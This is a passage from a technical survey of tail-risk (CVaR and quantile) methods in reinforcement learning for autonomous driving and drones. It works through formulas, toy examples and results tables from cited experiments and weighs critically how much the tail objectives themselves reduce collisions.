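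The same gradient can enforce a limit on CVaR instead of serving as the whole objective. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) is an early example. It estimates CVaR with a procedure based on the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula and uses policy gradients for both the objective and the constraint.

### Putting a limit on the tail

In constrained reinforcement learning, a tail constraint penalizes the policy using a tail measure instead of the average cost. The update of the multiplier λ also uses the tail measure, comparing it with the limit *d*.

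Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, made this change to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Their worst-case soft actor-critic has one critic for reward and another for cost. The cost critic predicts a mean *Q*<sub>c</sub> and a variance *V*<sub>c</sub> for the future cost of each action, and treats the distribution as a bell curve. The CVaR over the worst share *k* is then

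$$\Gamma=Q_c+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(k))}{k}\sqrt{V_c}$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its quantile function. For the worst 10%, the fraction is about 1.75. An action with a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 8 has a Γ of 29, which is over a limit of 25 even though the mean is well under it.

```
repeat:
    drive with the current policy and store each step
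    take a batch of stored steps
    update the reward critic and the cost critic
    Gamma = predicted tail cost of the policy's actions
    change the policy to raise: reward value - lambda * Gamma + variety bonus
    lambda = max(0, lambda + step_size * (average Gamma - d))
```

With a share of 100%, the method becomes the expected-cost version. Yang and colleagues show how a smaller share differs, using a two-step problem in which each move gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit on total cost is 1.95. After the first move, a policy that moves with probability 0.9 has an expected total cost of 1.9, which is below the limit, so an expected-cost multiplier falls. But the policy moves at both steps in 81% of episodes, for a total cost of 2, which exceeds the limit. The worst tenth of outcomes therefore has a cost of 2, and a CVaR multiplier rises.

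A bell curve describes crash costs poorly, so the formula can put CVaR too low or too high. The earlier policy, with zero cost in 90% of drives and a cost of 100 in the other 10%, has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula therefore gives a CVaR of about 63 for the worst 10%, when the true value is 100. If a policy instead has a cost of 1,000 in one drive in a thousand and zero otherwise, the formula gives 66 for the worst 5%, when the true value is 20.

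Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore replaced the bell curve with an IQN critic. They compared the two in a toy game in which some runs end early, so that the total costs form two clusters. Under a limit of 15 on the worst 10% of runs, the bell-curve version went over the limit and the quantile version stayed within it. (The bell-curve formula has also reached driving research. *GIN* (2022), a driving method that builds on WCSAC, prints Φ where the formula needs Φ⁻¹. Anyone who coded it as printed would multiply the standard deviation by 3.45 instead of 1.75 for the worst 10%.)

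Both versions of WCSAC update the multiplier λ from the critic's estimate of the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that the penalty stays too weak if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Its method instead calculates the CVaR for the multiplier from the realised costs of episodes. This estimate is less reliable when the sample is small. Tetteh and Fleming tested a multiplier driven by the ten most recent training episodes, and the worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode.

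A designer can limit an upper quantile instead. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep a running estimate *q* of the quantile and move it part of the way towards the sample quantile of each new batch. The penalty lowers the probability of costs above *q*, and the multiplier follows the quantile:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(q-d)\}$$

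The exact gradient of a quantile also involves dividing by the probability density at *q*, which is hard to estimate. Li and colleagues leave it out, because it is always positive and affects only the size of the step. (Their printed formulas attach the penalty to costs at or below *q*, which would punish the safer outcomes. The derivation requires costs above *q*.)

The tilt in the title refers to using different step sizes η to raise and lower the multiplier λ. Early in training, *q* might be 100 when the limit is 25, so each update raises λ by 75η. Later, even a policy with zero cost can lower λ by only 25η per update. With the same η in both directions, λ therefore rises quickly and falls slowly, and the policy is needlessly cautious in the meantime. While the quantile is usually above the limit, Li and colleagues make η small for increases and large for decreases. With their smoothing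 constant at 0.1, η starts at about 0.09 for increases and is close to 1 for the first decreases. This weakens the penalty while the policy is still unsafe, which matters less in a simulator than on a road.

The choice of measure can decide whether λ rises or falls. For the policy with a cost of 100 in one drive in ten and a limit of 25, the alternatives are:

| Measure that drives λ | Value | Value minus limit | Effect on λ |
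|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | −15 | falls |
| 90% quantile | 0 | −25 | falls |
| 95% quantile | 100 | +75 | rises |
| CVaR of the worst 10%, bell curve | 63 | +38 | rises |
| CVaR of the worst 10%, exact | 100 | +75 | rises |

A constraint on the 90% quantile relaxes faster here than one on the average. The quantile penalty also gives the same weight to a cost just above *q* as to one far above it, whereas the CVaR gradient weights each drive by how far its cost exceeds *q*.

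### The whole drive and its separate steps

The cost critic in WCSAC predicts future cost, and the constraint applies to that prediction at every state in the stored experience. If a drive has already had a cost of 20 and the predicted tail of the remaining cost is also 20, the drive currently meets a limit of 25, although its total cost could reach 40. Li and colleagues likewise pool the future costs of sampled states. Discounting widens the gap between the constrained cost and the total cost of the drive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 200 steps ahead has only 13% of its full weight.

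Yang and colleagues argue that applying the limit at every state is justified when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because any state can then count as a starting point. They report that it also works in practice when neither condition holds. But limiting the predicted tail at each step is still different from limiting the CVaR of whole drives.

Researchers call the CVaR of the total cost static CVaR. The step-by-step version, often called dynamic or nested CVaR, starts at the last step, replaces the possible costs there with their CVaR, then takes the CVaR again at the step before, and so on back to the first step. Lim and Malik proved in 2022 that choosing the action with the best predicted tail at each state, as IQN does, can fail to optimise either version. A small invented example shows how this happens.

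A car can take one of two routes, and its designer cares about the worst 50% of drives. Route A costs 0 or 5 with equal probability, then reaches a junction where the car can either wait, which costs 5, or go, which costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. Route B has two steps and offers no further choice. Each step independently costs 0 or 6 with equal probability.

| Plan | CVaR of the whole drive | Step-by-step CVaR |
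|---|---|---|
| A, always wait | 10 | 10 |
| A, always go | 8.5 | 11 |
| A, go after a cost of 5, wait after 0 | 8 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 12 |

At the junction, the greedy rule selects waiting because the tail is 5 for waiting and 6 for going. At the start, given that the car will wait at the junction, the value is 10 for route A and 9 for route B, so the rule selects B. But B is not the best plan by either measure. The best plan for the whole drive has a CVaR of 8, and the best step-by-step plan has a value of 10, compared with 12 for B.

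The plan with a CVaR of 8 depends on the cost so far. After a first cost of 5, the drive is already in the bad half, so the better choice is the one with the lower average cost. Going adds 3 on average, and waiting adds 5. After a first cost of 0, waiting keeps the total at 5, while going risks a total of 6. A policy that observes only the junction can't tell these cases apart, and the lowest CVaR it can reach is 8.5. The CVaR policy gradient works on the right quantity, the total cost of the drive, but it too can't find the best plan unless the policy's input includes the cost so far. Many researchers accept the simpler policy anyway, according to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026).

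The standard repair, which goes back to Bäuerle and Ott, uses the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula. For a fixed threshold *z*, minimising CVaR means minimising the expected excess of the total cost over *z*. That is an ordinary average, so ordinary training methods can handle it if the policy also observes how much of the threshold is left:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t$$

In the example, the right starting threshold is 5. After a cost of 5, none of the threshold is left, and the expected excess is 3 for going and 5 for waiting. After a cost of 0, all 5 is left, and the expected excess is 0.5 for going and 0 for waiting. The lower expected excess comes from going in the first case and waiting in the second, so the CVaR is 5 + 2 × (½ × 3 + ½ × 0) = 8. The right threshold isn't known in advance, so an outer search has to find it.

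Lim and Malik applied this idea to distributional critics, which can supply the expected excess for any remaining threshold. They also showed that if some policy without memory is optimal for CVaR, its quantile predictions are enough to recover the optimal policy with memory. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the running cost to the state for constrained problems, and its CVaR version performed about as well as WCSAC in a robot navigation test. Tetteh and Fleming tested a related method that tracks the remaining share of the cost budget and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. This method aims to keep every drive within the budget, which is stricter than a limit on CVaR.

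Under the static measure, the car in the example gambles at the junction only after things have already gone badly. If the first cost was an injury, few designers would want the car to take more chances for the rest of the drive because of it. The step-by-step measure avoids this problem because it ignores past costs, but it compounds pessimistic assumptions from one step to the next and is hard to translate into a share of drives.

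Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study a further measure, the CVaR of the cost of a single step once the system has settled into a steady state. Their algorithm learns from one continuous run and makes three linked updates. It adjusts a quantile estimate, then a table of action values based on the excess over that quantile, and then moves the policy gradually towards the actions with the lowest values. At the 95% level, the quantile estimate *v* follows

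$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,(0.95-\mathbf{1}\{c\le v\})$$

so it rises by 0.95η after a cost above it and falls by 0.05η after any other. The method needs a finite list of states and actions and continuously distributed costs, and the experiments concern machine replacement and energy storage. As Wang and colleagues note, the measure doesn't distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them. Ten bad steps in one drive count the same as one bad step in each of ten drives, which makes long-run CVaR a weak stand-in for the risk of a severe crash.

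### Chance in the traffic and gaps in the training

A bad outcome can result from unpredictable traffic, such as a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network hasn't learned, for example because its training data never included a pedestrian pushing a wheelchair. Adding such examples would reduce it.

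The quantiles in QR-DQN and IQN describe only the first kind, as the papers on both methods make clear. The tails in WCSAC, the CVaR policy gradient and the quantile constraint of Li and colleagues also measure only how outcomes vary in the training environment. If the simulator contains no wheelchairs, none of these penalties accounts for them. A critic can make a badly wrong prediction for an unfamiliar scene even when it predicts a narrow range of low costs.

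Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires an extra component, usually an ensemble of critics trained on different samples of the data. The critics' predictions should agree where they have had enough relevant experience and tend to diverge elsewhere. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* trains such an ensemble for driving through intersections without traffic lights. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of the critics' CVaR estimates, and aleatoric uncertainty by the average variance within each critic's tail.

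The framework's policy maximises the average of the critics' CVaR estimates, which does not reflect how much the critics disagree. In cost terms, five critics that all predict a tail cost of 4 give the same average as four that predict 0 and one that predicts 20, although the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 8 in the second. The tail objective therefore still penalises only randomness in the traffic. The critics' disagreement is used later, in a safety filter that corrects the policy's actions and adjusts the strictness of its constraints to the combined uncertainty.

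Some algorithms try actions because their critics disagree about them. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy with a penalty on the upper tail of cost, but collects experience with a separate policy that favours actions whose reward might be higher, or whose cost might be lower, than the critics predict on average. This fills gaps in the data at no risk to anyone in a simulator, but on a public road the people around the car would bear the risk of those trials.

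## Why can training on the worst cases fail or make a car too timid?

A CVaR policy gradient learns only from the worst drives in each batch, so it has few samples, and these seldom include good behaviour. Even when training works perfectly, a tail penalty can make standing still the best-scoring behaviour.

### Fifty drives out of a thousand

With a penalty on the worst 5% of drives, a batch of 1,000 simulated drives leaves 50 to learn from, or ten if the penalty covers only the worst 1%. Getting 1,000 drives in the worst 5% requires simulating 20,000.

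The fifty drives may also include no severe crashes. If a policy has a severe crash in one drive in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 drives contains one on average, but 37% of batches contain none. In those batches, the update only reduces less serious problems such as hard braking.

The shortage of tail runs slows training. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods using a fixed number of simulated steps. In one task, a method that learned from every run made 400 updates. The CVaR policy gradient made only 66, because it needed batches six times as large to get enough tail runs.

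A car that learns from recorded data can't run more simulations when the data contain too few crashes. In a toy task in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a short route crosses three hazards and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, while a longer detour is safe. The short route is better on average, but a planner that knows the crash probability and minimises CVaR rejects it. However, the dataset contains only a few observations of each hazard. If the three are equally dangerous, each causes a crash in about 10% of crossings, and five observations of one hazard will include no crash 59% of the time. A planner that relies on the observed crash rate would then estimate no risk at that hazard. The paper's method instead applies CVaR to a range of crash probabilities that fit the data.

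### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues described a more persistent failure in 2022 and called it blindness to success. In their example, a robot must reach a goal in a maze. The short path crosses a zone where a guard sometimes imposes a large penalty, and a long path avoids the guard. Each step adds a small penalty, up to a maximum of 32 steps. The short path is best on average, but the long path has the lowest CVaR for the worst 5% of runs.

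Early in training, the worst 5% of runs are all ones that meet the guard, so the algorithm learns to avoid the short path. The policy settles on staying put, which does better in the worst 5% of runs. Occasionally a run happens to take the long path and reach the goal, but the algorithm discards it because it is among the best in its batch and training uses only the worst 5%.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the policy inevitably gets stuck like this. Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 drives time out at a cost of 10 each, and the rest cost 9 or less. The worst 50 all cost 10, which is also the threshold, so they have no weight in the CVaR gradient and the policy doesn't change. Even if a better strategy halved the number of timeouts, the worst 50 would still all cost 10. Only a batch with fewer than 50 timeouts would produce a gradient, which practically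 never happens when 200 are expected.

Their remedy starts training on the average over all drives and gradually narrows to the target share of worst drives, so successful drives count while the policy is still learning the task. A sampler also learns which conditions are difficult (a harsher guard, for example) and generates them more often. The policy practises in hard conditions but still learns from the drives that go well in them. In their driving test, the policy kept slightly more distance than one trained on the average and used the accelerator and brakes slightly less. The extra distance was enough to prevent all accidents in the test.

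The sampler needs a simulator whose conditions it can control. Mead and colleagues also point out that a policy that starts by optimising the average can get stuck in that behaviour if the tail-averse behaviour is very different.

### Counting good drives without rewarding them further

Return Capping, the method of Mead and colleagues, keeps every drive and limits how much credit a good one can earn. It replaces any return above a cap with the cap itself. On the cost side, this is a floor *z*, and training minimises

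$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,z)\big]$$

Since max(*C*, *z*) equals *z* + (*C* − *z*)<sub>+</sub>, this is the expected excess from the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula with *z* held fixed. Mead and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises it also minimises CVaR if *z* is the upper quantile of the best CVaR policy. The algorithm moves *z* part of the way towards the current policy's quantile after each batch, rather than running an outer search for the best policy's quantile.

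In the timeout example, a floor of 9 makes each timeout count as 10 and every other drive as 9. The algorithm can then compare actions that led to a timeout with actions that didn't, and all 1,000 drives contribute. It ignores how far below 9 a drive's cost was, which is right when only the tail matters. But if the floor were set at the current quantile, which is 10, every drive would count the same and the gradient would vanish again. Mead and colleagues therefore keep the floor below a preset limit, which in several tasks is slightly less than the cost of doing nothing.

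They tested the method on a harder version of the guarded maze, in which the cost of steps never stops adding up. The guard is present in 20% of runs, and its penalty averages 32 when it is. One of the comparison methods, CVaR-PPO, applies PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to the worst 5% of runs only. Each method had six training runs:

| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Never learned to reach the goal |
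|---|---|---|---|
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Their "autonomous vehicle" task concerns route choice and involves no collisions. A stretch of highway has a cost of 1, 2 or 18, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and a stretch of lane has a cost of 7, 7 or 8. The highway has the lower average cost, 6.4 against 7.3, but the worse tail. On this task, Return Capping and CVaR-PPO performed about equally well after Mead and colleagues excluded two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs, which never learned to reach the destination. The ordinary CVaR gradient took much longer.

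The preset limit strongly affected the results in the mazes. When it equalled the quantile of the best CVaR policy, which is the right floor in theory, training settled on the short path. A looser limit worked better, probably because path length then made no difference at first, which gave the policy time to discover the long route. Mead and colleagues didn't compare their method with Greenberg and colleagues' method, so their results don't show which remedy is better.

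### Replaying rare events

Algorithms that store their experience can learn from a rare crash more than once. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, introduced the standard way of choosing which stored steps to repeat. Each step *i* has a priority *p*<sub>i</sub>, equal to the size of the critic's last prediction error on it plus a small constant. The algorithm draws the step with probability

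$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\,\omega}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\omega}}$$

With ω = 0, every step is equally likely, and a larger ω favours the surprising ones. As in importance sampling, each update also has a weight that corrects for the uneven draws:

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *N* is the number of stored steps. With β = 1, the correction is complete. Schaul and colleagues start with a partial correction and raise β to 1 by the end of training. On 49 Atari games, their method beat uniform replay on 41. The same rule and correction are still the starting point for newer work such as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025).

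Suppose a memory of 1,000 steps contains ten crash steps with an error of 5, and the other 990 have an error of 0.05. With ω = 0.6, the crash steps make up 13.8% of the draws instead of 1%. Under full correction, each crash step has a weight of 1/13.8, so on average the crashes have the same influence as under uniform sampling. The critic trains on them sooner and more often, but it still learns the ordinary expected cost.

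Without the correction, the critic learns a distorted average that is neither the expected cost nor CVaR. If an action has a cost of 100 in 1% of cases and zero otherwise, its expected cost is 1 and its CVaR over the worst 5% is 20. At the replay rates above, an uncorrected critic would estimate about 13.8. That estimate depends on the prediction errors and the contents of the memory, would change during training, and doesn't correspond to any stated share of worst outcomes.

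The priority also depends on the critic's prediction error rather than on cost, so a crash that the critic predicts accurately has a low priority and an unexpectedly smooth drive has a high one. A designer could instead base priority on cost, or reserve a fixed fraction of each batch for bad experience, as in a 2015 method that Schaul and colleagues describe. Such replay can provide more crash data for a tail objective, but the objective still has to define the tail. Li and Okhrin, for instance, replay rare high-risk events more often while training under a limit on average cost.

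### When standing still scores best

A car that never enters a junction has no collisions there, so its collision tail is zero. Whether it goes depends on the progress reward, the tail level and the penalty weight together. Suppose that crossing earns a reward *b*, waiting forever earns nothing, and a crash costs *K*. The policy maximises its average reward minus λ times the CVaR of the worst share *s*. If the crash probability *q* is smaller than *s*, the CVaR of crossing is *qK*/*s*. The car therefore crosses only if *q* is below

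$$q^*=\frac{s\,b}{\lambda K}$$

With a crossing reward of 1 and a crash cost of 100, the break-even crash probabilities are:

| Share of worst drives | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

If no gap in traffic is ever safer than the break-even value, the car waits forever. Doubling the progress reward cancels out doubling the penalty weight. In this simple case, a penalty on the worst 5% with a weight of 1 has the same effect as a penalty on the average with a weight of 20, so a risk-neutral policy with a heavy penalty can be just as timid.

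Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, observed such a policy in simulation. Their car merges or crosses at junctions where obstacles hide some of the traffic. A hand-written safety layer replaces any action that could lead to a collision under worst-case assumptions, and it prevented all collisions in the tests. The policy earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 whenever the safety layer has to step in. Kamran and colleagues trained an ordinary critic on the average return and an IQN critic whose tail level they could change after training. They compared both with a rule that always picks the fastest safe action. With accurate sensors, the results were:

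| Policy | Average crossing time | Emergency interference |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 7.7 s | 84 |
| IQN, fastest tail level | 9.8 s | 25 |
| IQN, most comfortable tail level | 11.7 s | 10 |
| Ordinary critic, average return | 20.0 s | 11 |

The interference figure is the summed squared jerk, or abruptness, of the emergency manoeuvres, divided by the number of drives. The IQN policy became slower as the share of outcomes it penalised shrank. But the slowest policy was trained on the average, so a tail objective can't have caused its timidity. The IQN figures look somewhat better than they should because Kamran and colleagues tried ten tail levels and reported the best one for each measure.

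Cars trained without a tail penalty can also stop completely. In *CRRL* (2026), policies trained with standard PPO spent 26–67% of their time stalled in simulations of a straight road, a roundabout and a T-junction. The proposed remedy includes hand-written rules that get a stalled car moving again, and these activated five to nine times per episode.

Mead and colleagues use a betting game to show how a policy trained on a true tail objective can come to a standstill. A player starts with 16 tokens and has an 80% chance of winning each of six bets. The best policy for the worst 20% of games places some bets and comes out ahead, but training with the CVaR policy gradient produced a policy that bet almost nothing. The fault here was that training failed to find the better policy, not that a penalty made waiting optimal, so raising the progress reward may not fix it.

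Designers can also penalise delay. Kamran and colleagues cite an earlier junction study by Isele and colleagues in which a higher penalty for running out of time made the car faster but riskier. In the formula above, such a penalty adds to *b*.

### Adapting the tail level to the situation

A fixed tail level makes a car equally cautious on an empty road and at a blind junction. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) presented an early CVaR method that lets people change the tail level after deployment. The IQN policy of Kamran and colleagues also allows this, but a person has to choose the level.

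Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, automated the choice for a small drone that flies among obstacles and detects them with four lasers. Every tenth of a second, their algorithm measures the spread of the worse half of the predicted returns. If the spread has grown, the algorithm penalises a smaller share of worst outcomes, down to about 10%. If it has shrunk, the share moves back towards 100%, which is the average. In 100 simulated environments with 12 obstacles each, the results were:

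| Share of worst outcomes | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| Fixed at 25% | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| Fixed at 100% | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The adaptive drone was much faster than the one fixed at the most cautious level and ran out of time less often. It collided in only two fewer flights in a hundred, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement. With six obstacles, it collided more often than the cautious drone, in 17% of flights against 15%. In 15 real flights each, neither drone collided, and the adaptive one was faster in all three test areas.

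This is good evidence that adapting the level can recover lost time, but a drone among stationary obstacles doesn't have to predict what other road users will do. The method also didn't help in front of a U-shaped obstacle, where every version of the drone got stuck in the corner, probably because such shapes had seldom appeared in training. And if the network wrongly predicted a narrow range of outcomes for an unfamiliar hazard, the algorithm would give less weight to the worst cases and make the vehicle bolder.

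## Do tail penalties reduce severe outcomes in driving experiments?

In most driving simulations, cars with a tail objective have had fewer collisions than cars without one, but have usually driven more slowly. None of the five experiments reported in detail here measured how hard the remaining collisions were, so they provide evidence about how often cars crash but little about severe crashes.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (September 2026) and *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) are the only two of the five that train the driving policy itself on a tail objective. *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, 2019) trains a policy on the average return and applies CVaR only when selecting actions. *RiSE-Drive* and the planner of Meng and colleagues use CVaR to rank or adjust planned paths.

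### Training on the worst quarter of returns

The September 2026 framework, RUDC, controls a car at a simulated four-lane intersection without traffic lights. The only other road users are vehicles that follow a rule-based driver model. The policy earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for a collision at any speed. It also loses points at every step when the car is within two metres of another vehicle. Training maximises the average of the worst 25% of predicted returns, and a safety filter then corrects the policy's actions.

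*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* compares RUDC with soft actor-critic (SAC), which optimises the average, and with DSAC, a version of SAC with one distributional critic that also appears to optimise the average. Each method had three training runs. In one test the car drives to random destinations in moderate traffic, and in the other it turns left across denser traffic than in training. A violation is a drive that ends in a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

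| Policy | Violations, random destinations | Violations, dense left turns | Completed trips, random destinations | Average speed, random destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 35.3% | 75.4% | 8.5 m/s |
| DSAC | 14.6% | 21.6% | 80.8% | 8.3 m/s |
| RUDC without the filter | 10.1% | 15.5% | 89.4% | 7.8 m/s |
| RUDC with the filter | 4.5% | 7.9% | 92.3% | 7.3 m/s |

Comparing DSAC with unfiltered RUDC comes closest to isolating the tail objective. RUDC's violation rate was 31% lower on the random trips and 28% lower on the dense left turns, and it drove about 6% more slowly on the random trips. But RUDC also has five critics, while DSAC has one. The extra critics alone probably don't explain the difference, since an ensemble version of SAC had violations in 15.2% of random trips, slightly more than DSAC. (The ensemble's figures for the dense left turns can't all be right, because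 completed, stalled and violating drives add up to 106%.) The gap between RUDC and DSAC on the random trips, 4.5 percentage points, is also smaller than DSAC's standard deviation of 5.3 points.

Adding the filter lowered violations by another 5.6 points on the random trips, so it contributed at least as much as the tail objective. The full system's 4.5% is a poor estimate of the effect of CVaR alone.

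When a filter with fixed strictness replaced the adaptive one, the car had violations in 4.6% of random trips, almost the same rate as with the full system. But it completed only 9.2% of the trips and got stuck in 86.2%.

A further test changed only the tail share, so it best isolates the effect of the tail objective. Violations generally fell as the share narrowed from 100% of returns towards 10%, but at the most cautious settings the policy treated ordinary situations as dangerous and froze. The paper shows these results only in a graph and describes 25% as the best compromise.

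### Choosing among plans by their tails

*RiSE-Drive*, a paper for a conference in November 2026, starts from DrivoR, which proposes 64 candidate paths and picks the one with the highest score. It leaves the part that generates the paths unchanged and replaces the part that scores them. The new scorer predicts how each path would turn out in four possible futures and summarises the results as ten quantiles, of which the lowest two give the CVaR of the worst 20%. The ranking score is

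$$\text{score}=\text{mean}-0.5\,(\text{mean}-\text{CVaR})-0.1\,\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation across the four futures. This is half the mean plus half the CVaR, minus a small penalty for instability. Ignoring that penalty, a path with a mean of 90 and a CVaR of 60 scores 75, and a path with a mean of 86 and a CVaR of 78 scores 82. A ranking by the mean would choose the first path, but the new scorer chooses the second.

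The scorer trains on targets that include a tail measure, but this training doesn't change which paths the car can propose. If all 64 candidates are dangerous, the scorer can only pick the least bad one. The tail measure is also coarse, because the worst 20% of four equally weighted futures is the worst of the four.

The NAVSIM benchmark follows each planned path for a few seconds through recorded traffic that doesn't react. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.5 out of 100, cutting the shortfall from a perfect score by about half, while the progress score fell from 89.1 to 88.7. On a harder set of scenes with artificial disturbances, the collision score rose from 90.2 to 91.5 and the progress score fell from 70.0 to 68.7.

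Most of this improvement came from components other than the tail-based ranking. *RiSE-Drive* includes a test that starts from a stripped-down DrivoR and adds the new components one at a time. The collision score rose from 98.4 to 99.3 before the risk-sensitive ranking was added, and the ranking contributed the last 0.2. That step introduced the CVaR term and the instability penalty together, so CVaR alone may have contributed less. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.2 is hard to interpret.

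In a third test, the car drove through reconstructions of real scenes, and its actions changed what it saw next. The overall driving score rose from 35.7 to 39.5, with the largest gain in the most difficult scenes. Average route completion hardly changed, but in the easiest scenes it fell from 80.9% to 76.5%. This drop looks like the usual loss of progress from more cautious driving, in the scenes that needed caution least.

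Meng and colleagues' June 2026 planner adjusts one path instead of choosing among many, and its tail term isn't used in training. They compared it with several other methods, including DIPP, a similar planner that uses a single forecast of the traffic. They tested single five-second plans on thousands of recorded situations, and also had each planner drive continuously through 100 scenarios from each of two datasets. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the car.

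| Test | Best earlier planner | Tail-penalising planner |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo data, plans that collide | 3.71% | 0.96% |
| Argoverse 2 data, plans that collide | 6.82% | 4.63% |
| Waymo data, successful continuous drives | 67% | 96% |
| Argoverse 2 data, successful continuous drives | 93% | 92% |

Little of the jump from 67% to 96% success on the Waymo data can come from CVaR. Meng and colleagues never tested their planner with the CVaR term replaced by an average, but they did test a version that assumes every other vehicle will keep its current speed and rate of turning. That version has only one forecast, so there is no tail to penalise. It succeeded in 91% of drives, and its single plans collided in 1.86% of cases. The range of futures and the better forecasts together therefore account for about five of the 29 percentage points. A good starting plan mattered far more, since success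 fell to 66% without one.

The number of predicted futures also made little difference. Collisions occurred in 1.09% of plans with five futures, 0.96% with ten and 1.30% with 20. On the Argoverse 2 data, the planner had no advantage in continuous driving and travelled a shorter distance than DIPP (26.4 metres against 30.7).

### The first experiments

In the cleanest early test, by Bernhard and colleagues, a car turns at a T-junction where other cars have right of way. The other drivers brake for the car in their lane in only half of the drives, and the car gets no advance information about which drives these are. Its critic, a QR-DQN network, predicts 200 quantiles of the return for each of four accelerations.

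Training used the average return. During the tests, Bernhard and colleagues ran the same trained network with two selection rules. One picked the acceleration with the best average return, and the other picked the one with the best average over the worst 70% of returns. Each rule drove 10,000 times in each of four scenarios:

| Manoeuvre | Collisions, average rule | Collisions, CVaR rule | Crossing time, average rule | Crossing time, CVaR rule |
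|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, up to two other cars | 0.61% | 0.08% | 4.76 s | 4.84 s |
| Left turn, up to four other cars | 2.06% | 1.08% | 5.34 s | 5.43 s |
| Right turn, up to two other cars | 2.90% | 1.64% | 3.57 s | 3.67 s |
| Right turn into a platoon | 1.15% | 0.00% | 6.98 s | 10.83 s |
| All four | 1.68% | 0.70% | 5.16 s | 6.19 s |

With the cautious rule, collisions fell by more than half overall. The rule added only about a tenth of a second in three of the four scenarios. Almost all of the added time came from the fourth, in which the car faced a platoon (a line of cars) and waited much longer at the entrance to the junction. Bernhard and colleagues also tried a risk measure that shifts probability towards bad outcomes instead of cutting off the good ones. It performed about as well in the other three scenarios, but the car never entered the junction when it faced the platoon.

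In one recorded drive, the average rule selected the hardest acceleration after 1.2 seconds because the likely reward for crossing quickly outweighed a long tail of bad outcomes. The car crashed. Under the CVaR rule, which excludes the best 30% of outcomes, the car accelerated more gently and crossed safely.

Bernhard and colleagues also trained the network with only the drivers who never brake. This removed uncertainty about driver type, and they attribute the remaining spread in the network's predictions to imperfect training. The CVaR rule still lowered the collision rate from 2.10% to 1.18%. Some of its benefit may therefore come from leaving a margin for errors in those predictions rather than from handling rare behaviour in traffic.

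*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (WCPG), published the same year by researchers at Apple, argues against applying CVaR only when the car chooses an action. The critic's predictions assume that the car will follow its original policy afterwards, but the car will keep choosing cautiously, so the predictions are for the wrong policy. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledged that their car's choices could be inconsistent over time, but their results show that applying CVaR this way can still work, at least with a tail share as mild as 70%.

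WCPG trains the policy on CVaR directly. The policy controls only the car's acceleration as it turns left across traffic or merges onto a highway. Other drivers yield to the car, ignore it or speed up. The network takes the tail share as an input, which training picks at random for each drive, so one network can be set to different levels of caution after training. The researchers ran 100 trials per setting.

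In the left-turn task, the network had no collisions at the nominal 2% setting but collided in 15% of trials at 100%, which is meant to be the average. The difference grew when the researchers moved the network, without retraining, to CARLA, a more realistic simulator. There the car collided in 42% of left turns at the 100% setting but completed all of them without a collision at the cautious 20% setting.

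Other results in the paper weaken this case. DDPG, the algorithm that WCPG extends, also maximises the average, yet it had no collisions in the left-turn task under training conditions. Ignoring the tail therefore doesn't by itself explain WCPG's 15% collision rate at its average setting. That rate may reflect the difficulty of training one network for every level of caution, and it makes the tail settings look better by comparison.

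The merging task shows the price. With faster or denser traffic than in training, the results were:

| Policy | Collisions | Completed merges |
|---|---|---|
| WCPG at 2% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
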